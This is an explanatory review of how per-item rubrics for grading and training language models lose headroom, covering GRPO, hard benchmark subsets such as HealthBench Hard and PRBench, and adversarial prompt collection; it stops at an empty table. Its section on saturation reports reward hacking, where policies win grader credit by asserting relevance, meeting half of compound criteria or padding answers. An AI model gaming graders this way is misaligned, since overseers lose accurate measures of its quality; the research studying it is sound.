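# Restoring rubric headroom through harder prompts and revised criteria

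## Per-item rubrics and how they run out of headroom

A per-item rubric is a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt to a language model. Each criterion describes either a merit that earns points or a fault that loses them, and a response either meets it or doesn't. Researchers use these rubrics for open-ended tasks like medical advice or scientific explanation, which have many good answers, so a program can't grade a response by comparing it with a single correct one. They first used the rubrics to grade models and now also use them to train models. A rubric becomes less useful for both purposes when a model's responses earn nearly all the available points, because the scores no longer distinguish its better responses from its worse ones.

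Specialists often write the rubrics. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, describes HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which physicians wrote a separate rubric per conversation. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, by Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), annotators working on everyday prompts wrote an average of 10.4 criteria per prompt, and experts in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics wrote 18.0. Both groups followed the same rules: a criterion should cover one thing, overlap with no other criterion, and be objective enough to check on its own. Much of the training research relies on rubrics written by language models, so its numbers may not apply to expert-written ones.

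A second language model, the grader, reads the response and returns a yes or a no for each criterion. The usual score is then

score = points earned ÷ total positive points

where faults subtract from the points earned. Suppose a rubric offers 10 points for merits and takes away 4 for one fault. A response that collects 7 points of merits and commits the fault scores (7 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.3. The maximum is 1, and a bad enough response can score below zero.

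### From grading to training

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, moved from grading with rubrics to training with them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, each response receives a number called a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded responses more likely. This had worked best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, with a reference answer at hand, for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. They then used these rubrics to supply the rewards for training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

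They tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the grader judges each criterion and a formula adds up the points. In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. Implicit aggregation did somewhat better. On HealthBench, it achieved a relative improvement of up to 31% over training on a grader's overall rating without a rubric.

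Another experiment, using prompts from HealthBench itself, compared human-written and model-written rubrics. Training on human-written rubrics led to a score of 34.8%. Training on model-written ones led to 35.9% if the model had seen a reference answer when writing them and 32.0% if it had not. Training with the rubric-free rating led to 23.9%. Access to a reference answer seems to have mattered more than whether a person or a model wrote the rubrics. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) describes rubric-based training as increasingly the default for open-ended tasks.

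Most of this work trains the model, here called the policy, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, 16 of them in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, and the grader scores them all. Each response then gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the group's scores vary. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Because the advantage depends on how a response compares with the rest of its group, training will push the policy away from a response that scores 0.9 if the group averages 0.95.

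Suppose a rubric has three criteria worth 8, 5 and 3 points, and a policy writes four responses that all meet every criterion. Each response earns 16 of 16 points and scores 1.0. The group mean is also 1.0, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is zero too, and implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The policy learns nothing from this prompt, even if the responses differ in ways the rubric leaves out.

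Now an expert adds a 4-point criterion that two of the four responses meet. The total rises to 20 points. The two that meet it score 20 ÷ 20 = 1.0, and the other two score 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8. The mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are +1 and −1.

How many points the new criterion is worth hardly matters here. If it were worth 1 point, the scores would be 1.0 and about 0.94, the standard deviation would shrink in proportion, and the advantages would still be +1 and −1. A criterion's points matter only relative to those of other criteria that also separate the group. *RuACT* (2026) shows that a criterion that every response meets, or that none meets, adds the same amount to every score and cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean, so giving it more weight cannot make it affect the advantages.

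The same rescaling makes a nearly saturated rubric sensitive to grader error. If three of the four responses meet the new criterion, the fourth gets an advantage of about −1.7, even if it failed only because the grader made a mistake.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead awards points for each fault a response avoids and divides the total by the sum of the absolute values of all points. The response that scored 0.3 above would score (7 − 4 + 4) ÷ 14 = 0.5. For any one prompt, this only shifts and rescales the scores, so the GRPO advantages stay the same.

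### Distance and spread

Headroom is the room a rubric leaves for better responses to score higher than the policy's current ones. People might measure either of two quantities as headroom, and the two can diverge.

Headroom can mean distance, which is how far the policy's scores lie below the maximum, or spread, which is how much its responses to one prompt differ in score. *Focal Reward* (2026) uses the word to mean distance, and its method gives extra weight to the criteria that are furthest from full satisfaction. Distance also matters to someone who maintains a benchmark and wants to know whether next year's model can still improve on it, but GRPO depends on spread.

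A rubric can have distance without spread. Suppose all four responses in the example meet the 8-point criterion and miss the other two. Each scores 0.5, which leaves half the points unearned, but every advantage is zero because the scores are identical.

Single criteria often fail to distinguish between the responses in a group. *RuACT* tracked Qwen3-4B, another small model, through GRPO training on medical prompts with model-written rubrics. Across 122,768 observations of a criterion on a prompt, no response in the group met the criterion 25.19% of the time, and every response met it 35.69% of the time. The model could usually produce the missing behaviour when asked. In a test on 100 criteria that no response had met, adding the criterion to the prompt raised the rate of meeting it from 1.13% to 91.25%. Without that addition, 64 fresh responses contained a success for only 21% of such criteria.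 The model had much room to improve on these criteria, but GRPO couldn't learn from them because every response in the group failed.

Spread with almost no distance is possible too. On a 100-point rubric, two responses with 100 points and two with 98 fall short of the maximum by 1% on average, and their advantages are still +1 and −1. (Some distance has to remain, because a group in which every response scores 1.0 has no spread.)

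In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that also wrote its own rubrics and examined 32,653 groups of responses. Every response scored at least 0.8 in 75.4% of the groups, but only 24.5% of all groups had no spread. So about half of all groups scored in the top fifth of the scale and still gave the policy something to learn from. Chen and colleagues conclude that the quantity to watch is the spread within each group, not the mean score.

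In 95.5% of the groups without spread, however, every response scored 0.8 or more, while every response scored 0.2 or less in only 2.2%. This is compatible with the large share of never-met criteria in the *RuACT* data, because one rubric can contain both criteria that are too hard and criteria that are too easy, and a rubric in which no response meets any criterion is much rarer than a single criterion that no response meets.

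Distance and spread both depend on more than the rubric. In *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026) treat the ability to draw out responses of differing quality as depending on both the prompt and the policy. A rubric that has saturated for a strong model may still separate a weaker model's responses.

### Why rubrics saturate

A policy may meet nearly every criterion because it has mastered the task, because the criteria are too loose, or because it has learned to satisfy their wording without doing what the rubric's writer wanted. The scores look the same in all three cases, but each case needs a different remedy.

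When a policy has mastered a prompt, its responses deserve full marks. Kim and colleagues argue that if a prompt is too easy for the current policy, all of the policy's responses succeed and the grader has no difference in quality to detect, however good the grader or rubric is. An expert could still invent a criterion on which the responses differ, but it would probably reward a difference that doesn't matter.

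Chen and colleagues try to detect a related situation automatically. When a group's scores barely differ, they measure how many three-word sequences the responses share and how close their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) are. They set the group aside if the responses are alike on both measures, and attribute the lack of spread in scores to the rubric if the responses vary. This filter is useful, but it can't establish mastery, because eight near-identical responses may all be mediocre and varied ones may be equally good.

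Loose criteria give full marks to responses that an expert would rank differently. Rezaei and colleagues, in their work on online elicitation, use the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses both score 1.0, although one adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide and the other adds an accurate but irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. *RubricHub* (2026) addresses the same weakness with instructions for turning a generic criterion such as "Answer is correct" into one that requires the answer to handle a particular exception and prove a particular claim.

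A saturated criterion may conceal real differences between responses. In the *RuACT* experiments, a separate model rated how well each response fulfilled a criterion, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratings varied in 71% of cases where every response had met the criterion, compared with 29% where none had. This suggests that loose criteria are common, at least in model-written rubrics. But the 71% includes any variation, however small, and no expert checked the ratings, so the share of cases with a difference worth rewarding may be much lower.

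How loose a criterion is also depends on who reads it, so sharper wording helps only as far as the grader can apply it. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewrote a rubric for emotional-support conversations in terms of things a grader can count. Disagreement among strong graders fell by 85%, but a weak grader's judgments barely changed.

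The remaining cause is gaming, in which a policy exploits the grader or the rubric. Rezaei and colleagues mention that a policy can exploit the grader simply by writing that its advice is the most relevant, a claim the grader often accepts.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this kind of exploitation over training. At regular intervals, they took the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit and measured how much of that credit a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. The rejected share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts with a weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. In the most common error, about a third of cases, the grader gave credit when a response met only one part of a two-part criterion. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports a similar divergence on HealthBench prompts, where training reward rose while stricter graders found that the responses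 fulfilled less of the rubric. The training graders had kept giving credit for content that the responses omitted.

A better grader doesn't remove the problem if the rubric has gaps. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a medical model before and after training with the strong grader. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but the same kind of judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's responses were more complete, but the judges rated them lower on factual correctness, relevance and especially conciseness. About 90% of the points in these rubrics rewarded including something, so a policy could gain by adding material, and little in the rubric penalised padding or error. The judges were again language models, though all three on the panel had the same overall preferences.

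These rubrics were far from saturated, since the trained model met 42.5% of the criteria that rewarded a response for including something, up from 27.6%. Gaming can therefore begin long before a policy reaches the maximum score, and a saturated score may result from gaming that started much earlier.

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a rubric-writing model alongside the policy, describes how a fixed rubric starts out too strict and becomes too easy. Early in training, the policy fails most criteria, so its responses all score low and the scores give it little guidance. As the policy improves, more and more responses meet the same criteria, until the rubric no longer registers finer differences in quality. Learning then stalls, and the policy can collect points through superficial shortcuts.

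Ding and colleagues offer this as motivation for their method and do not measure the stages. The *RuACT* data fit it only partly. In 75.06% of the groups, the rubric contained both a criterion that every response met and one that no response met. The combined share of these two kinds of criteria also stayed close to 60% at the checkpoints examined. A rubric can apparently be too strict and too easy at once, which suggests that the shift from too strict to too easy happens criterion by criterion.

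### Two things to change

Harder prompts or revised criteria can restore headroom. Finding or writing tasks on which the current policy still falls short is the natural choice when it has mastered the old ones, because rewording the criteria can't usefully separate equally good answers. If the rubric is loosely worded or has gaps, its criteria can be added to, split, tightened or removed after reading responses. Splitting a compound criterion can also prevent the grader's most common error.

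Kim and colleagues compared revised criteria with harder prompts on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, using 4,000 training prompts and three tests of instruction following. Training on fixed rubrics gave an average score of 50.51. Adding criteria aimed at the policy's current weaknesses gave 51.04, and adding a requirement to a prompt whenever two of the policy's responses to it looked equally good gave 51.96. The gaps are small, and the highest-scoring method changed the rubrics as well as the prompts, because each new requirement came with its own criteria.

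## Hard subsets of prompts on which current models score low

The simplest way to get harder prompts is to select them from an existing set. Researchers run several models on every prompt, then report results separately on the lowest-scoring prompts, which form a hard subset. Nobody has to write new prompts or criteria, because each prompt keeps its rubric.

Four choices define a hard subset: a pool of prompts, a panel of models that answer them, a score for each prompt and a cut-off. The score is normally the panel's average:

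prompt average = sum of the panel models' scores on the prompt ÷ number of models

Researchers sort the pool by this average and keep the prompts below the cut-off, usually a share of the pool such as the lowest fifth. Which prompts count as hard depends on the panel, because a panel with different weaknesses would score low on other prompts.

A low average score leaves room below the maximum, but it doesn't guarantee that scores vary between responses to the same prompt, which GRPO needs. Anyone choosing training prompts also has to sample the policy several times on each prompt and check for this variation.

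### PRBench and its harder half

In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark of 1,100 legal and financial conversations and a hard subset of it. They recruited 182 professionals to write it. The legal writers all had law degrees, and the finance writers had a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years of experience. Each wrote questions that professionals or their clients would ask, then a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria worth between −10 and 10 points each. A second expert reviewed and edited the work. When independent experts checked the finished rubrics, agreement on the criteria was 93.9%.

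Akyürek and colleagues then ran 20 models three times on every question and graded the answers with OpenAI's o4-mini. They averaged the models' scores on each question and kept the lowest-scoring half, which was 300 of 600 questions in finance and 250 of 500 in law.

The top score fell from 0.51 on all the finance questions to 0.39 on the hard half, and from 0.50 to 0.37 in law. If the same model led on both sets, it must have scored about 0.63 on the easier half in each field, because the full score is the average of the two halves. So even the easier questions were far from saturated. Using only the hard half widened the gap between the top score and the maximum from about 0.5 to a little over 0.6, a modest gain for discarding half the questions.

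Akyürek and colleagues gave several models web search to test whether they had scored low on the hard half only because they couldn't look things up. On the hard legal questions, o3's score rose from 0.352 to 0.398, GPT-5's hardly changed and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.297 to 0.255. No model scored above 0.40 in either field, so the headroom didn't depend on withholding tools.

### HealthBench Hard

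HealthBench contains 5,000 medical conversations, which OpenAI produced with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 of these conversations, on which the leading models of the time did especially badly. Its cut-off is much stricter than PRBench's.

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the selected conversations as clinically complex and ambiguous, but two of its examples suggest that a conversation can also score low for simpler reasons. In one, a user demands a definitive cause for a headache and refuses to give more information. The medicine is easy, and the rubric rewards an answer that expresses uncertainty and recommends professional advice.

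In the other example, a patient with haemophilia, a clotting disorder, is bleeding into a joint and losing blood pressure. The rubric awards 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The response that Ravichandran and colleagues graded mentioned fluids but gave no dose and didn't tell the user to call for help, so it scored (7 − 10) ÷ 25 = −0.12. If it had opened by telling the user to call for help, it would have scored 17 ÷ 25 = 0.68. A single common omission can put a prompt in a hard subset, and a model that learns to avoid it can quickly gain a lot of points.

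When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported HealthBench Hard scores, out of 100, of 0.0 for GPT-4o, 7.9 for o1, 31.6 for o3 and 46.2 for GPT-5 in its thinking mode. On the full set, the same models scored 32.0, 41.8, 59.8 and 67.2. The gain from o3 to GPT-5 was about twice as large on the hard subset (14.6 points) as on the full set (7.4 points). The gap between two open-weight models was also wider on the hard subset. OpenAI reported 30.0 for gpt-oss-120b and 10.8 for gpt-oss-20b, a difference of 19.2 points, compared with 15.1 on the full set.

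GPT-4o's score of exactly 0.0 is probably a floor. According to Akyürek and colleagues, HealthBench's overall score is the average across all prompts, with any negative average raised to zero. GPT-4o most likely had a negative average, and a slightly better or worse model could have received the same 0.0. Very hard prompts can therefore make a benchmark unable to distinguish between weak models.

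### How long the headroom lasted

Later scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompany the models' releases. OpenAI adjusts these scores for length because a longer answer has more chances to meet criteria. On HealthBench Hard, it subtracts 3.92 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. GPT-5's answers averaged 2,880 characters, so its score fell by (880 ÷ 500) × 3.92 = 6.9 points, from 41.6 to 34.7. The last column of the table gives scores on HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark of tasks for clinicians.

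| Model | Hard, unadjusted | Mean length on Hard (characters) | Hard, adjusted | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.6 | 2,880 | 34.7 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.4 | 4,049 | 25.4 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.9 | 2,585 | 34.3 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.3 | 2,161 | 29.1 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.8 | 2,289 | 31.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.1 | 1,751 | 33.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34.2 | 1,697 | 36.6 | 64.7 |

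Small differences in this table are not reliable. GPT-5's unadjusted score is 41.6 here but was 46.2 at its release, and OpenAI warns that figures for older models come from more recent versions of those models. Ravichandran and colleagues quote earlier figures of 0.40 for GPT-5.1 and 0.42 for GPT-5.2, whereas GPT-5.1 has the higher unadjusted score above. OpenAI also revised GPT-6 Astra's scores in September 2026 because it had misconfigured the original evaluation.

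HealthBench Hard still has plenty of headroom, since GPT-6 Astra's adjusted score is more than 60 points below the maximum, but scores on it have almost stopped rising. GPT-6 Astra was released 13 months after GPT-5, and its adjusted score is only 1.9 points higher on HealthBench Hard, compared with 18.5 points higher on HealthBench Professional. Most of the visible progress on the hard subset came within a few months of HealthBench's publication in May 2025.

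The newer models may be no better at these conversations, or a better answer may be unable to earn many of the remaining points, for example because some criteria are wrong. OpenAI leans towards the second explanation for HealthBench as a whole, which it believes is approaching a noise ceiling. A noise ceiling usually means the level above which differences in score reflect errors in the rubrics and grading more than differences in quality. OpenAI adds that gains on HealthBench Professional have predicted gains on its other internal tests much better, and it recommends using that benchmark instead.

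Some evidence suggests that systems can earn more of the points. Ravichandran and colleagues report a score of 0.68 on HealthBench Hard for DR. INFO, an assistant that retrieves reference material before answering. However, they work for the company that makes it. Their scoring formula also doesn't adjust for length, so the result isn't directly comparable with the adjusted scores.

### HealthBench Professional and enrichment

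HealthBench Professional has 525 tasks, chosen from 15,079 candidates. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* describes three kinds of task: consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. About a third of the tasks came from red teaming, in which doctors looked for weaknesses in the models. OpenAI also overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

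That factor is an enrichment ratio, the share of hard tasks in the selected set divided by their share in the pool. If a tenth of the pool were hard, a ratio of 3.5 would make hard tasks 35% of the benchmark, or about 184 of the 525. A model that averages 30 on hard tasks and 70 on the others would then score 56 on the benchmark, compared with 66 on the whole pool.

Enrichment has two advantages over a cut-off. It leaves easier tasks in the set, so weak models are less likely to all score zero. It also lets researchers estimate the score on the original pool by giving each hard task less weight and each easier task more. In the example, this reweighting changes the score from 56 back to 66. The correction works only if researchers know which tasks belonged to the hard group and tasks were selected at random within each group.

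When OpenAI released the benchmark in April 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8 and Grok 4.2 scored 36.1. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 when it ran in ChatGPT for Clinicians. Physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7.

The physicians' score is hard to interpret. OpenAI selected for tasks that its models did badly on, which should have lowered the models' scores more than the physicians'. Several models matched or beat the physicians anyway. The models may have given better answers, or the rubrics may reward a kind of thoroughness that physicians don't usually put in writing.

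Headroom on this benchmark is shrinking faster than on HealthBench Hard. In April, GPT-5.4 scored 51.9 points below the maximum. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 16.6 points higher than GPT-5.4, reducing the headroom by about a third.

### Regression to the mean

A model's score on a hard subset can rise when researchers run the same model again, an effect called regression to the mean. The score on a prompt depends partly on how hard the prompt is for the model and partly on luck, such as which response the model happened to write and how the grader happened to read it. Choosing the lowest-scoring prompts favours those on which the model was unlucky, and the bad luck mostly doesn't recur in a second run.

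Grading alone can produce a lot of variation. Akyürek and colleagues found a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 between o4-mini's judgments and those of experts, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two experts agreed with each other about as well, with a kappa of 0.59.

Suppose that a model's true scores on the prompts in a pool average 50 and have a standard deviation of 15. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 is then added to each score in a run. Variances are squared standard deviations, and they add, so the share of the observed variance that comes from real differences is

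15² ÷ (15² + 10²) = 225 ÷ 325 ≈ 0.69

If both the true scores and the noise follow bell curves, a prompt observed at 30 has an expected score on a second run of

50 + 0.69 × (30 − 50) ≈ 36

These prompts appear to have become 6 points easier, even though the model hasn't changed. Some of the prompts that scored 30 really are that hard, but more of them are somewhat easier and scored low by chance.

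The same calculation applies to a whole subset. With these numbers, the lowest-scoring fifth of the prompts would average 24.8 in the run used to select them and 32.5 in the next, a false improvement of 7.7 points. The lowest-scoring half would rise from 35.6 to 40.0, or 4.4 points, so a stricter cut-off produces a larger false improvement.

Researchers can avoid this by selecting prompts with one run and reporting scores from another. They can also reduce the noise by averaging several responses to each prompt. If they average four, the noise falls from 10 to 5, the share of the variance due to real differences between prompts rises to 0.9, and prompts observed at 30 will average about 32 on the next run.

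A large panel has the same effect. In PRBench, 20 models answering three times each produce 60 scores per prompt. If the noise in a single score were 10 and the errors were independent, the noise in the average would be 10 ÷ √60 ≈ 1.3, and a prompt that scored 30 would score barely above 30 on a retest. So random error probably explains very little of the fall in PRBench's top scores from about 0.5 to below 0.4.

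Repeating runs removes only errors that vary between them. If a criterion is wrong, or the grader always misreads it, the prompt scores low every time, so flawed items tend to collect in hard subsets.

### Scoring the models that chose the subset

Models also have different weaknesses that persist across repeated runs. One may be weak on tax law and another on drug doses. If researchers use a model's scores to choose the subset, they will tend to select prompts it is weak on, and it will score lower on the subset than an equally good model whose scores were not used.

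Suppose that models A and B both average 50 on a pool of prompts. Their scores vary across prompts because of difficulty common to both models, with a standard deviation of 12, and each model's own strengths and weaknesses, with a standard deviation of 9. With no random noise, the total standard deviation for each model is √(144 + 81) = 15, as before, and the correlation between the two models' scores is 144 ÷ 225 = 0.64.

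Now researchers keep only the fifth of the prompts on which A scores lowest. If scores are again normally distributed, A averages 29.0 on this subset, 21 points below its pool average of 50. B's shortfall is only 64% as large, so B averages 50 − 0.64 × 21 = 36.6. B therefore appears to be 7.6 points better than A, even though the two are equally good on the full pool. Taking more samples from A won't remove this gap, because A's weaknesses on these prompts are real.

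Selecting the prompts with a bigger panel of models reduces the bias against panel members. Suppose the subset is the fifth of prompts with the lowest average score across 20 models with independent weaknesses. Each panel member then scores about 33.0 on it, and an equally good outside model scores about 33.4. The outsider's unfair advantage shrinks from 7.6 points to about 0.5. But models from one developer often share weaknesses, so 20 models from a few developers may reduce the bias no more than a much smaller number of unrelated models would. PRBench's panel of 20 included several models from OpenAI and several from Anthropic.

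The safety tests in the GPT-6 Astra card show the same problem outside rubrics. OpenAI tested its models on prompts that attacker models had written to get past the safeguards of earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says is expected because the prompts targeted earlier models. OpenAI attributes Astra's high refusal rates to better training, and half of the prompts did come from an attacker that it hadn't used in that training. But Astra would probably have had some advantage even without better training, because the attackers hadn't targeted it.

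The gap between scores on the full HealthBench set and HealthBench Hard was 28.2 points for o3 and 21.0 for GPT-5. OpenAI chose the hard subset before it released GPT-5, so the gap may be smaller because GPT-5 doesn't share all the weaknesses of earlier models. GPT-5 may also have simply improved more on hard prompts. The overall scores aren't enough to separate these explanations. Researchers could try to do so by using newer models to choose a second hard subset from the same 5,000 conversations. If older models had a smaller gap with that subset than with the original, the choice of models used to select the prompts would explain part of GPT-5's gain.

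For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI rated difficulty against its own frontier models. This should have lowered OpenAI's scores relative to Anthropic's and Google's, so it can't explain GPT-5.4's narrow lead over Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI may have had other advantages, since it built the benchmark and tested its own models on it, as The Decoder points out.

Researchers can correct for weaknesses peculiar to the models used to choose a hard subset by comparing a different group of models on it. No compared model is then at a disadvantage because its own low scores determined which prompts were chosen. The new group should also be unrelated to the old one, because a later version of a model may inherit its weaknesses. But changing the group can't correct for weaknesses that all current models share, or for criteria that are wrong whichever model is graded.

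### A prompt that only one model family fails

If the four models of one family score 0.1 on a prompt and 16 other models score 0.6, the average across all 20 is (4 × 0.1 + 16 × 0.6) ÷ 20 = 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.4, the prompt doesn't count as hard. If the panel contained only those four models, the average would be 0.1 and the prompt would be among the hardest in the pool.

Akyürek and colleagues report gaps of this size in PRBench, but between single models on groups of related criteria, not between model families on single prompts. On criteria about international tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok-4 scored 0.16. On a similar group of finance criteria, the best model scored 0.76 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.34. GPT-5 and Grok-4 average 0.40 on the tax law criteria, so a ranking by averages treats them the same as two models that each scored 0.40.

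Whether to keep such a prompt in the hard subset depends on the purpose. For a benchmark that compares developers, it is fairer to select prompts using the broad panel's scores. A subset selected using only the failing family's scores would be full of prompts like this one and would make that family look worse than it is. The prompt can remain in the full benchmark, where it records a real difference between models.

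A ranking based on the broad panel discards this prompt because other companies' models do well on it, even though a model from the failing family has a lot to gain from training on it. A developer training such a model should rank prompts by that model's own scores and use the other models as a check. GRPO still needs some of the trained model's responses to succeed. Success by the other models shows that a response can earn the points, at least as the grader awards them. If every model fails a prompt, it may be too hard for all of them or its rubric may be wrong.

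## Adversarial prompt collection by experts

A hard subset is drawn from existing prompts, and few of those are difficult for a model that scores well on nearly the whole pool. In adversarial prompt collection, people instead write new prompts to make a given model fail. The writer sees the model's response and, if it is good, changes the prompt and tries again. The doctors' red teaming for HealthBench Professional was work of this kind.

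### The collection loop

Suppose a tax lawyer wants a prompt that a particular model can't handle. She asks how long a client can work in Spain before becoming a tax resident, and the model correctly explains the 183-day threshold. She then adds that the client's husband and young children live in Spain. Spanish law presumes in this case that the client is resident unless she proves otherwise, but the model repeats the 183-day rule and tells the client not to worry.

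The lawyer samples a few more responses to check that the mistake recurs, then writes a rubric. One criterion awards points for mentioning the presumption, and others cover the rest of a good answer. A second tax lawyer reads the prompt, the responses and the rubric, and checks whether the model was wrong. If the second lawyer thinks it was right, they revise the prompt or discard it.

Each project also needs an acceptance rule that specifies which models must fail a prompt, and how often, before the prompt enters the set.

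### Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

Researchers first used this loop on tasks with fixed answers. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a passage and decides whether it makes a statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. They gave online workers a passage and one of these labels, and asked them to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would misjudge. Workers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt. They had up to 5 attempts per passage in the first round of collection and 10 in later rounds. Two other people checked each apparent model failure, and a third settled disagreements.

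After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new data and had workers try to fool it. Confirmed model errors fell from 18.3% of all statements in the first round to 8.1% in the second. The third round added new kinds of text, and the rate was 8.6% overall but only 6.9% on Wikipedia passages. Checking eliminated nearly half of the apparent errors. Over the three rounds, the model disagreed with the writer on 18.5% of statements, but checkers confirmed an error on only 9.5%.

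*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the method into a public web platform for NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Confirmed error rates on the four tasks ranged from 33% to 44%. *Dynabench* left open-ended writing to later research, because it is harder to establish that a model has failed when there is no fixed answer. It suggested asking the prompt writer whether the response was good enough. A per-item rubric makes that judgment more explicit, but the prompt writer still needs some standard before the rubric exists to recognize that the model has failed.

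### Results on data from other sources

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested whether adversarial questions make better training data than ordinary ones. They randomly assigned workers to three groups. Two groups wrote reading-comprehension questions meant to fool a small language model of the time, either BERT or ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model present. All three groups used the same passages and received the same base pay, but workers facing a model also earned a bonus for each question that fooled it, which could double their pay. Because assignment was random, differences between the groups' questions must come from the method and not from which workers chose to use it.

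Kaushik and colleagues then trained some models on adversarial questions and others on the same number of ordinary questions. The models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on adversarial tests from earlier work. On one of these tests, a third model, RoBERTa, gave exactly the right answer 21.9% of the time after training on questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions.

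On 12 datasets from other sources, the result mostly reversed. BERT did significantly better on 9 of them when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on questions that had fooled it, and the gap was more than 10 percentage points on 6 of those 9. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it scored 35.1% after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on the ones that had fooled it.

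Much of this loss seems to come from keeping only the successful attacks. Kaushik and colleagues also trained BERT on a random sample of the adversarial group's questions, whether or not they had fooled it, and its BioASQ score was 30.3%. Adding each set to 23,100 existing questions also reduced the gap between ordinary questions and successful attacks from 11.6 points to 7.1.

Nie and colleagues' results look more encouraging. Adding all three rounds of adversarial data to RoBERTa's training raised its score on the adversarial tests from 32.8% to 53.7%, while its score on SNLI, an ordinary NLI dataset, barely changed (92.7% to 92.6%). But the training data also included SNLI examples, so the SNLI result shows only that the model didn't get worse at a familiar kind of test.

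Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that Kaushik and colleagues had stopped too early, after a single round. They ran 20 rounds of natural language inference (NLI) data collection under three conditions: no model, a fixed model, and a model retrained after every round. They then tested models trained on each condition's data on about 1,000 statements that experts had written without a model. The no-model data gave the best results over the first four rounds. By the end, training on data from the retrained-model condition led to 26% fewer errors than training on the no-model data.

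This answers Kaushik and colleagues only in part. Wallace and colleagues used just ten passages to make 20 rounds affordable, and the expert test covered the same ten. Their experiment shows that many rounds of attack can cover familiar material more thoroughly, but they didn't test unfamiliar material, where Kaushik and colleagues found losses.

### Fairness to the model attacked

Writers who attack one model may produce a test that is unfair to it. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* by training a range of models on ordinary data and testing them on Adversarial NLI and a similar question-answering set. Both sets were harder than ordinary tests for all the models. In the last two rounds of Adversarial NLI, most models scored at about chance, but RoBERTa-Large, the kind of model that the writers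 had attacked, scored well below it. Since a model guessing at random would score at chance, this suggests that the test contains a disproportionate number of questions that RoBERTa-Large in particular gets wrong.

Phang and colleagues caution that two datasets and two attacked models are too few for firm conclusions. Their larger experiments, with 18 models, used an automatic filter to remove easy items from existing data, which is closer to selecting hard subsets than to collecting adversarial prompts. Filtering with stronger models made the rankings of other models unstable and favoured items on which human labellers disagreed. They showed these problems only for filtering, not for prompts that people write.

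### Acceptance rules in recent sets

Recent projects apply the loop to much stronger models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected academic questions with short, fixed answers. Three others use a separate rubric for each item. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models keep track of long conversations, and *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they follow many instructions at once. *XpertBench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) contains tasks that professionals contributed from their own work.

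| Set | Acceptance rule | Size | Top score in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
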